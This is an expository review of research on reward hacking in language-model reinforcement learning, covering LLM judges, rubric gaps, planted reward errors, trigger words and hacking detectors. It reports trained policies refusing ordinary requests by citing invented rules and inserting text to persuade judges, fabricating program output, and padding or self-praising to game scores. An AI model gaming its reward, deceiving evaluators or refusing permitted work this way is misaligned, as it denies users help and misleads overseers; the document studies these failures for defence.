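When a task has no answer key, a stronger model can serve as the gold judge. It reveals reward hacking only if it rejects responses that the training judge wrongly accepts. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies whose responses misled both judges. An experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates a judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric.

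### Small judges trained on a gold judge's scores

The gold judge of Liu and colleagues was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which gave each response a score from 0 to 9. About 164,000 of these scored responses served to train smaller Qwen3 models as judges. Judges without reasoning, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output the score directly. Reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion, first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning along with its score, a step called distillation. They then trained with GRPO on the reward

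1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

where s is the gold judge's score and ŝ the small judge's. An error of two points costs about 0.05, and an error of nine points costs the whole reward. This second stage mainly taught the judges to finish properly. It cut malformed outputs from between 5 and 10 per cent to under 1 per cent.

The policies were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps on about 117,000 other prompts, with responses of at most 2,048 tokens. The 8B reasoning judge wrote about 980 tokens on average before giving a score, while the policies answered without reasoning first. The results therefore concern reasoning in the reward model and are weak evidence of how a reasoning policy would behave.

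The reward was the judge's expected score. If a judge assigned a probability of 60 per cent to a score of 9 and 40 per cent to a score of 7, the response's reward was 8.2. Fractional rewards separate responses that would tie on whole-number scores, which matters because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of responses with equal rewards.

### High scores from both judges

Policies trained with non-reasoning judges showed the usual pattern of reward hacking. Most eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the training judge on held-out prompts, while their gold scores fell. This happened with judges of every size, although with larger judges the gold scores peaked higher and fell later. A KL penalty did not prevent the reward hacking.

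The gold score also rose with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A developer who saw only the two curves would have considered these runs successful.

Liu and colleagues then read the responses and found that the policies had learned to refuse ordinary requests by citing invented rules and to add text assuring the judge that the refusal was correct. All 100 responses they inspected from one Llama policy followed this pattern. The judge's prompt already included an instruction to treat any response crafted to win a high score as very poor. gpt-oss-120b still rated the refusals highly after several rewrites of the prompt aimed at this pattern.

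The late jump in the gold score was therefore a sign of hacking. The slower rise before it may have been real improvement, but the gold score isn't enough to confirm that, since it failed on the later responses.

The same Llama policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a baseline model. The scores in the table are corrected for style. The baseline, which scores 50, is Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for the hard prompts.

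| Model | Creative writing (%) | Hard prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with 8B judge comparing pairs | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with 4B judge scoring single responses | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |

An 8B policy that had learned to refuse requests scored higher in creative writing than GPT-4.1, which was also the judge. The benchmark uses different prompts and a different judge, so the weakness isn't limited to gpt-oss-120b. But the policies that started from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did much worse on the benchmark, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the difference in starting model.

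The second row of the table comes from a judge that picks the better of two responses. Each response's reward was the share of the other seven responses in its group that it beat. If the judge is consistent, these rewards always average one half, so the training reward can't rise however much the policy changes. Liu and colleagues therefore tracked progress by comparing the policy with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o. Training also took roughly six times as long, because eight responses form 28 pairs to compare. As in the earlier runs, the policy's gold results got worse with a non-reasoning judge. They improved with a reasoning judge because the policy learned to mislead the gold judge. GPT-4.1 tended to mistake demands that the policy had written into its response for demands from the user.

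### Which judges kept the two scores together

Liu and colleagues varied the training judge to find out why the reasoning judges gave such different results. The table shows how closely each training judge agreed with the gold judge on ordinary responses, measured by Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100.

| Training judge | Agreement | Gold score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Hacked |
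| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Hacked |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.10 | Hacked |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.99 | Hacked |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.94 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled, high effort | 89.34 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled, medium effort | 85.99 | Lower on average than at high effort |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled, low effort | 79.88 | Hacked more severely than at medium effort |

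A judge's agreement on ordinary responses hardly predicts whether it will be hacked. The two 4B judges differ in agreement by less than one point, yet only the distilled one led to high gold scores. The judge with the highest agreement, a 14B model given a rubric written by the gold judge for every prompt, was still hacked. Rubrics raised an untrained 14B judge's agreement from 41.73 to 60.90, but after fine-tuning they added only about two points.

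The effort settings refer to how long the gold judge reasoned when it produced the training examples. The resulting 8B judges wrote 43, 200 and 982 tokens on average. Gold scores were higher with more reasoning, but the low-effort judge also had fewer training examples (about 125,000, versus about 165,000 for the others).

Reasoning judges also needed the right training and a large enough model. Policies trained with an off-the-shelf Qwen3-4B as the reasoning judge soon received higher rewards, but their gold scores improved only a little. With the distilled 1.7B reasoning judge, gold scores still fell during training, though less than with the non-reasoning 1.7B judge.

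Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning, and suggest that detailed supervision of the process may matter more than supervising the final score. A less encouraging explanation is that distillation may copy the gold judge's blind spots along with its reasoning. A policy that exploits the small judge then also exploits the gold judge, and the two scores stay close. A judge trained another way makes errors that the gold judge doesn't share, so the hacking shows up as a gap between the scores. If this is right, the last column measures how closely each judge imitates gpt-oss-120b, including its mistakes, and not which judge produces the most helpful policy.

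These experiments can't show which of the two explanations is right, because the same model produced both the training scores and the gold score. Replacing that model with GPT-4.1 would not have exposed the problem, and people found it only by reading the outputs. When researchers inject a known bias into a judge, they avoid this difficulty because they know what to look for.

### A misapplied criterion and a missing one

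A rubric divides a judge's task into smaller questions. A bad response can still score well if the judge misapplies a criterion or the rubric omits one that matters. Suppose a rubric for a question about a child's fever requires the answer to say which symptoms need emergency care. A judge misapplies this criterion if it accepts "see a doctor if you are worried". If the rubric has no criterion about false statements, a response with a wrong drug dose can earn full marks even from a judge that applies every criterion correctly.

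*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures these faults separately. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another model that answers without a long trace. It was trained with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, with responses of up to 2,000 tokens. The judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Separate runs used GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge of the previous experiment, as the strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 provided the gold score. On medical responses from the policy before GRPO training, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3 per cent of all criteria and the strong judge 4.8 per cent, according to the panel's majority.

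To track misapplied criteria during training, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 steps apart. They looked at the criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. For example, if the judge credits ten such criteria of equal weight and all three panel members reject four of them, the share is 40 per cent.

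| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39 to 65% | Rose from 63 to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run, about two-thirds of the new credit from the weak judge was undeserved. Some of this was due to chance rather than anything the policy learned, because a criterion can gain credit when the policy happens to word its answer differently. Such accidents make up a larger share of the new credit once real improvement slows.

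The scores are firmer evidence. In the medical run with the weak judge, the training reward rose until the end, but the panel's score went from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36. Scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, followed a similar pattern with GPT-4.1 as the grader. They rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 at step 450. The run with the strong judge ended at 0.316. The paper says the weak-judge run lost 25 per cent of its gain, but the scores in its table work out to 19 per cent. The policy still finished better than it started, but its HealthBench score would have been higher if training had stopped at step 200.

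The size of the policy made little difference to this kind of hacking. With policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of new credit that was undeserved started near 39 per cent and again rose by about 25 percentage points. The larger policies reached higher panel scores, however.

The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In 36.0 per cent of cases, the response met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 34.6 per cent, the judge credited something that the response implied but never stated, and in 29.4 per cent it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions, so a better judge reduces the misapplication of criteria but does not eliminate it.

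Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is costly, so the paper also proposes a stopping signal that needs no judge. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers compare how probable those responses are without the rubric and with it:

Δ = average per token of [log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, rubric)]

Here x is the question and y is the response. Δ is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if given the rubric. In all four main runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak judge's reward was highest at or near the end of training, so it gave no reason to stop earlier. But Δ compares the policy only with its own attempts to follow the rubric, so it can't reveal anything that the rubric leaves out.

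### A better score on an incomplete rubric

Missing criteria caused trouble even with the strong judge. The panel compared responses from the medical policy before and after training. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained policy on 78.4 per cent. They also rated the responses from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
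|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help to explain this. About 90 per cent of their weight went to things a response should contain, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to consult a doctor. Under 9 per cent went to checking whether statements were true or whether the response avoided something undesirable. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can go wrong. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent for required content, but fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent for truth and avoiding undesirable content. Its responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

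These longer responses contained more false claims, mostly because they contained more claims. The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with how many content criteria a response met. A patient reading the whole answer would still see more errors, even though each claim was about as likely to be false as one in a shorter response.

The prompt for the comparison without a rubric still gave the judges instructions that favour the untrained policy, which somewhat weakens the 78.4 per cent result. It told them to score a response that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. It also tied the correctness rating to the number of errors, with no allowance for length. On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating dropped much less, from 4.64 to 4.41. No human readers compared the responses, so we don't know which verdict patients or doctors would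 agree with.

A stronger judge still helped overall quality. In medicine, the average loss in one set of ratings was 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. But even the strong judge can't deduct marks for a fault that no criterion mentions. Penalizing such faults requires a different rubric or a different way of turning the rubric into a reward.

### Scoring criteria together

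*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) attributes much of the problem to summing scores on separate criteria. Suppose a medical rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is to send the patient to hospital at once. A response that misses only this one scores 0.9, and a policy can make up for the missed referral with reminders to rest and drink water.

The paper's alternative, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort the criteria into two to five groups before training. A response earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. With two groups of five, the response that misses the referral earns 0.5, since the four other criteria in that group no longer count. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the response has a specified fault, such as delaying urgent care.

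The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps, with reasoning mode off and responses limited to 8,192 tokens. They used one judge for training and another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for evaluation. Coverage in the table is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that were held out from training. These criteria measure whether the decision in the response is right for the specific patient.

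| Reward in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Criteria added up, shorter responses | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Adding up the scores for each criterion raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. Grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Making responses 42 per cent shorter recovered almost none of it, so length alone did not cause the loss.

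*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents this result as evidence against the view that missing criteria explain the problem. The result does show that the same criteria can do more or less damage depending on how the judge's verdicts are combined. But every policy trained on a rubric reward remained far below the untrained model on appropriateness, so something other than how the verdicts are combined must account for most of the loss. The rubric's wording clearly matters in science, where grouping the criteria unchanged recovered at most 3.2 points and ProRubric, which also rewrites them, recovered 7.5.

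The rule does not have to be all-or-nothing either. A judge that read the whole list and gave one overall score did as well as ProRubric in medicine, and a version with partial credit for each group reached 36.3. Under all these rewards, no single criterion earns a fixed amount by itself.

Under strict grouping, a policy that is still weak at the task gains very little reward from meeting one critical criterion. If the criteria in a group are independent, meeting one more of them raises the expected reward by the group's weight multiplied by the probability that all the others are met. With four other criteria, that probability is 0.66 if each has a 90 per cent chance of being met, but only 0.06 if each has a 50 per cent chance. When the researchers put all criteria into a single group, about two-thirds of GRPO's groups of responses had identical rewards and therefore provided no training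 signal.

The same effect may explain a disappointing result from a test before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded the change in reward, in points:

| Edit | Criteria added up | Same criteria, in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
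| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

A harmless rewording changed each reward by about one point. Grouping therefore removed the reward for merely mentioning things, and the failure clauses heavily penalized a needless test. Yet deleting the most important advice, the fault ProRubric is designed to penalize, lowered the reward by only 2.2 points. If an answer already fails a group for another reason, missing one more criterion in that group doesn't lower the reward further.

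Supervised fine-tuning on example answers released with the rubrics, one of the paper's baselines, did better in medicine than any of these rewards. Its appropriateness score was 66.3, and it scored about the same as ProRubric on HealthBench. It did worse on other tests, losing 5.7 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions where ProRubric matched the untrained model. Other proposals still sum the criteria but drop some at random during training.

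### Repairing rubrics before training

Grouping doesn't add missing criteria, except for what the failure clauses cover. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find these gaps before a policy exploits them. One language model writes a response meant to satisfy every criterion in a rubric despite having a serious fault. If the judge gives this response full marks and a second judge confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the faulty response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact. The cycle runs for at most seven rounds.

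In one of their examples, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris. A response that names Paris but says it is in Asia gets full marks, so the repair adds a check for the false statement. In another, the rubric asks for a definition of convergence without saying what a correct definition contains, so a wrong definition passes. The repair spells out what the definition must contain, which also leaves a judge less room to misapply the criterion.

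Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of responses in which the better one was known. Rubrics written directly from the prompt ranked 70.1 per cent of the pairs correctly, and repaired rubrics ranked 77.1 per cent correctly. Most of the gain depended on having the attacking model write deliberately faulty responses. Accuracy was 71.7 per cent when it only described possible faults and 72.8 per cent when it wrote ordinary responses. The rubrics barely grew (from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on average in one of the test sets), so most of the improvement came from better criteria, not more of them.

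They then trained three policies of 3 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO, using rubrics for 2,000 prompts. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating rubrics. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 28.9 per cent before training, 30.2 with direct rubrics and 33.6 with repaired ones. Because this win rate corrects for length, the gain is indirect evidence that the policies did not simply pad their answers. The reported results don't compare the training reward with a gold score over the course of training, so they can't show how much hacking the repairs prevented.

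The evaluation also relied on GPT-4.1, which had preferred the refusing Llama policy in the earlier experiment. The repair process has a similar weakness. It changes a rubric only when the second judge detects the fault, so a response that misleads both judges leaves the rubric unchanged.

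## Experiments with planted reward errors

Some researchers start with a reward they trust, add an error to it, and compare training with and without the error. They know in advance which responses the reward overrates, whereas researchers using real judges had to infer the judge's errors from the responses it overrated. The original reward can also serve as the gold score. These experiments directly test how random errors differ from blind spots, and whether anyone can predict the damage before training.

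### Random errors

The simplest planted error reverses verdicts at random. Researchers use J for the gap between the average rewards of right and wrong responses. It equals 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, where ρ⁺ is the false positive rate and ρ⁻ is the false negative rate. In the earlier example, these rates were 10 and 20 per cent, so J was 0.7. A check that accepts right and wrong responses equally often has a J of 0. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that accuracy improves when J is positive, drifts when J is zero and falls when J is negative. If J is positive and there is no KL penalty, noise should affect only the speed of learning, so a noisy run should eventually catch up with a clean one.

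Some policies tolerate a lot of noise. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on Python problems. The validation reward stayed within 1 point of the clean run at noise rates up to 20 per cent, and within about 2 points at 30 per cent. They warn that their confidence intervals allow for larger losses and that these results don't set a general threshold. Gupta and Joshi describe a run by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of questions, which makes J only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82 to 72.02 per cent, compared with 75.85 per cent without noise.

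Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed at 30 per cent noise, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. In Gupta and Joshi's synthesis, 44 of the 46 training studies used a Qwen model, which leaves a serious gap in the evidence about other models. The training setup also matters. In another study, which trained for a fixed number of epochs with a KL penalty and without clipping the updates, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points.

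Noise does more harm when it affects individual responses than when it affects a whole group. If all eight responses to a question are wrong and the check reverses every verdict, the rewards are still equal, so GRPO learns nothing from them. If the check instead has a 10 per cent chance of reversing each verdict independently, there is a 57 per cent chance of at least one false positive, and a response that is the only one accepted gets a very large advantage. This may explain why, according to Gupta and Joshi, reversing 10 per cent of individual rewards lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points in Plesner and colleagues' experiments.

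False positives also lower the score more than false negatives at the same J. In coding runs with J = 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when false negatives dominated and 14.6 when false positives dominated, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. One possible reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. On a problem that the policy solves 1 per cent of the time, the advantages of right and wrong responses differ by about 10.0 in a large group if the check is perfect. With 30 per cent false negatives, the average difference is 8.4. With 30 per cent false positives, it is only 1.5, because so many wrong responses earn reward that the standard deviation grows.

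Accuracy can improve even when the reward contains no useful information. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Training may have amplified a style of reasoning the model already had, or the model may have already seen the test problems. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 per cent of them.

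Developers can correct for reward errors when they know the error rates. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two corrections in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. One replaces each reward r with (r − ρ⁺) / J. In the example with J = 0.7, an accepted response gets 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14, so right responses average 1 and wrong ones average 0. Dividing by a small J also magnifies the noise. The other correction needs only the false-negative rate and was more stable under heavy noise. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against an error that a policy can learn to exploit, which would make the false-positive rate rise during training.

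### Trigger words in arithmetic problems

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted systematic errors in problems that ask for the sum of three to six decimal numbers, some of them subtracted. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with DAPO for up to 500 steps, with four responses per problem. Responses could have up to 2,048 tokens but averaged about 300 in clean training. In some runs, the check accepted any response that contained a chosen trigger word. The table gives accuracy on new problems, in per cent:

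| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts answers that are off by less than 10% | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response with "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response with "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The two words had such different effects because each led the policy to answer in a different way. The policy rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. Once every response contained the word, all the rewards were equal and learning stopped. The policy rewarded for "python" wrote a short program and made up the program's output. For example, it gave −33.054 for 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which equals 79.637.

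The second policy had lost much of its ability to solve these problems. Given 16 attempts at each, it solved 4.0 per cent, while the untrained Qwen model solved 86.2 per cent. The plateau at 64.3 per cent may represent less learning than it seems to. The untrained model scored 20.6 per cent at the sampling temperature used in training, but 53.3 per cent at a lower one, which favours the most probable tokens. Much of the gain could therefore come from making already likely answers more likely.

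Systematic false negatives did much less harm. When the check rejected every response in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive words that caused the language detector to misclassify its responses. Learning these workarounds delayed both models' progress, but they then improved at arithmetic.

### Which triggers a policy learns

Egashira and colleagues looked for measurements that predict these outcomes. One is how often the policy produces the trigger before training. The other, the conditional advantage, measures whether responses with the trigger tend to be right. To calculate it, they work out each response's advantage from the true answers and average over the responses that contain the trigger t:

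C(t) = average of A*(y) over all responses y that contain t

Suppose two of four responses are correct, so the correct ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. C is +0.33 if the trigger appears in both correct responses and one wrong one, and −1 if it appears only in the wrong ones. This calculation excludes the reward for using the trigger.

They then trained a separate OLMo policy for each of about 60 three-word phrases. The untrained model used each phrase in 5 to 15 per cent of its responses, so these runs don't cover very rare triggers. Four of the phrases show the range of results:

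| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The first two phrases occur in ordinary correct solutions, so training on right answers helps make them more common. They do limited damage because the policy still does the arithmetic. The last two, "let me verify" and "reason step by", occur with wrong answers, so the outcome depends more on how often they appear. The policy stopped using "let me verify" and learned almost normally. With "reason step by", which comes from the prompt, the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering.

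In Gupta and Joshi's summary, the loss of accuracy follows the product of the initial frequency and the conditional advantage. These four phrases don't fit that formula, and the two factors are more informative separately. The product is −0.008 for "let me verify", which did almost no harm, and +0.011 for "add the first", which held the reward at 0.72.

A trigger's effect also depends on how often it earns the reward. When "python" earned the reward 80 per cent of the time, it delayed training but didn't cause a complete collapse. At 50 per cent, the policy didn't exploit it and learned almost as well as with a perfect check. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that measure depends only on true answers and doesn't change with how often the trigger is rewarded. A likelier explanation is that solving the problems soon earned more reward than using the trigger.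 The policies started with about 20 per cent of answers right, so a trigger that worked half the time earned more only until accuracy passed 50 per cent.

A check that makes fewer errors can still lead to a less accurate policy. Egashira and colleagues compared a check that accepted near misses on both sides of the true answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided check made fewer errors at first but led to lower accuracy, especially for OLMo, probably because the policy learned to give answers that were consistently too high or too low.

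In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) kept the error rate fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Their policy, a network of about 100,000 parameters that multiplied single digits, was small enough for them to calculate the probability of every possible answer. The check accepted one wrong answer to each of 64 problems. Before training, wrong answers made up about 13 per cent of what the check accepted. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training reduced that share to 2.5 per cent, and true accuracy was 97.4 per cent. When all 64 problems had the same wrong answer, the share rose to 16.0 per cent, and true accuracy was 84.0 per cent.

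This happens because all the problems share weights. If a wrong answer is rewarded on only one problem, updates from the other 63 make that answer less probable everywhere, but if it is rewarded on all 64, no updates counteract it. The effect disappeared when each problem had separate parameters. The size of the increase is uncertain because one of the ten runs with a shared answer collapsed and raised the average. Still, the choice of which errors to repair matters, since two repairs that removed the same number of errors differed by up to 38 points in true accuracy.

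Using an accurate check occasionally also helps. In Egashira and colleagues' runs, using one at every tenth step mostly prevented the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using one at every second step. The policy usually kept the trigger and combined it with correct arithmetic. The faulty check then rewarded every response equally, so the policy could learn only from the accurate check.

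The main pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32B OLMo model, but an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B behaved differently. It never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger had no effect. A reward that accepted near misses, which had caused a plateau in the base models, usually made the Qwen model collapse.

### Biases added to a judge

Judges of open-ended answers can have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment named CHERRL that adds one known bias at a time. One judge scores the response against a rubric, and a second looks for a chosen feature:

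reward = rubric score + 0.5 · b

Here b is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The rubric score alone is the gold score, though it still contains the first judge's natural biases. Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B, and the policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO. The tasks came from HealthBench and VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following problems.

Wang and colleagues dated the start of hacking to the first step at which two measures had both passed their thresholds: the gap between reward and rubric score, and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result.

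| Feature rewarded | Tasks | Start of hacking (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good wishes | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 |
| Three-part layout | VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 |
| Good wishes | VerInstruct | Never | – |
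| Set layout | HealthBench | Never | – |

The odds ratio shows whether the feature was more common in good responses than in poor ones during the first 60 steps. If 20 per cent of good responses and 10 per cent of poor ones have it, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and the ratio is 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in poor responses.

Self-praise had the lowest ratios, and the policy exploited it last. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature spreads faster when it often accompanies good work. The phrases with a positive conditional advantage support this idea, but six runs are weak evidence, and the case with the highest ratio was only the third fastest. The comparison also omits ratios for the two biases that the policy never exploited, which would be an important test of the idea. Wang and colleagues think those features may have been too rare for the policy to discover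 in time.

A model that discovers a bias may still be unable to exploit it. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the required layout only 66 per cent of the time, compared with at least 95 per cent for the other features. In the VerInstruct run, the share of top-scoring responses with the layout took about 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 per cent, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

The bias toward self-praise, which took longest to discover, lowered HealthBench scores the most. The untrained model scored 42.8, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. The policy rewarded for particular words reached only 44.4, and the one rewarded for good wishes reached 43.2. The policy rewarded for self-praise fell to 36.1.

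Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for signs of hacking without access to the separate scores. The better version of the agent estimated the start of hacking to within 16 steps in five of the six hacked runs and was 82 steps late in the layout run. A monitor that judged sampled steps one at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Because all six runs contained hacking, this comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

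### An exact score for explanations

Even in CHERRL, the gold score comes from a judge. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) chose a task that lets a program calculate the true score of an explanation. The policy explains why an access-control system allowed or blocked a request from an AI agent. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data, and their values can combine in 124,416 ways. The program can check every combination to find the smallest sets of features that determine the decision regardless of the other features' values.

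The true score is 2PR / (P + R), with deductions for excessive length or a wrong decision. Precision P is the share of cited features that belong to any of these smallest sets, and recall R is the share of the best-matching set that the explanation cites. One explanation cited eight features, three of which belonged to these sets. Its precision was 0.375 and its recall was 1, so it scored 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues then trained policies on seven kinds of faulty reward. The sufficiency proxy, for example, measures only how fully the cited features determine the decision. Citing all ten features always determines it fully, so a policy can cite unnecessary features without lowering its reward.

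### Selection error and the audit before training

To compare the faulty rewards before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured selection error. This is the probability that a reward prefers the worse of two explanations with different true scores, with ties counted as half. Suppose two features settle a decision, and the sufficiency proxy gives three explanations these illustrative scores:

| Explanation | True score | Proxy score |
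|---|---|---|
| Cites both features | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Cites one of them | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| Cites all ten features | 0.33 | 1.0 |

The proxy correctly ranks the first explanation above the second, which adds no error. It ties the first with the third, which adds 0.5, and wrongly ranks the third above the second, which adds 1. The selection error over the three pairs is 1.5 / 3, or 0.5. A reward that scores every explanation too high by the same amount has no selection error, and GRPO cancels this bias.

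The audit uses each reward to score six kinds of prepared explanation, including precise, incomplete and padded ones, and records whether the reward is too high or too low on average. The audit does not require a policy, but predicting the outcome also takes a short trial run to measure how often all the responses in a group get the same reward.

The prepared explanations included padding, the fault that the policy later learned to exploit. An audit for the arithmetic task would similarly need examples with invented program output to detect the danger of "python". Such an audit can measure only the weaknesses that someone thought to test.

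### Four outcomes of training

The policy was Qwen3-4B, which wrote explanations of at most 220 tokens. It started with a true score of 0.731 and trained for 150 steps against each reward. The table shows the audit results on the type of access rules used in training, and the final true scores on rules the policy had not seen. Where the table lists two scores, they come from two separate runs.

| Reward | Selection error | Average bias | Final true score | Outcome |
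|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | Improved |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 | Hacked |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 | Hacked |
| Decision only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 | Stopped learning |
| 15% random misreading | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 | Diluted |
| One access rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 | Harmless |
| LLM judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 | Harmless |

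In the first sufficiency run, the proxy score on unseen rules ended at 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. During training, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5, but the explanations shortened from 65 words to 57, so monitoring length, as MiniMax did, would not have detected this kind of padding.

The decision-only reward stopped providing a training signal because the prompt already contained the decision. Nearly every response repeated it correctly, so all the rewards in a group were equal in 137 of the 150 steps.

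Random misreading reduced true quality about as much as hacking did. With ten features, misreading each one 15 per cent of the time changes the set of cited features for about 80 per cent of explanations, so the noise is heavier than the 15 per cent rate suggests. The practical difference is that the training score ended at 0.515 and 0.346 in the two noisy runs but close to 1 in the hacked ones, so a developer would have seen a warning only in the noisy runs.

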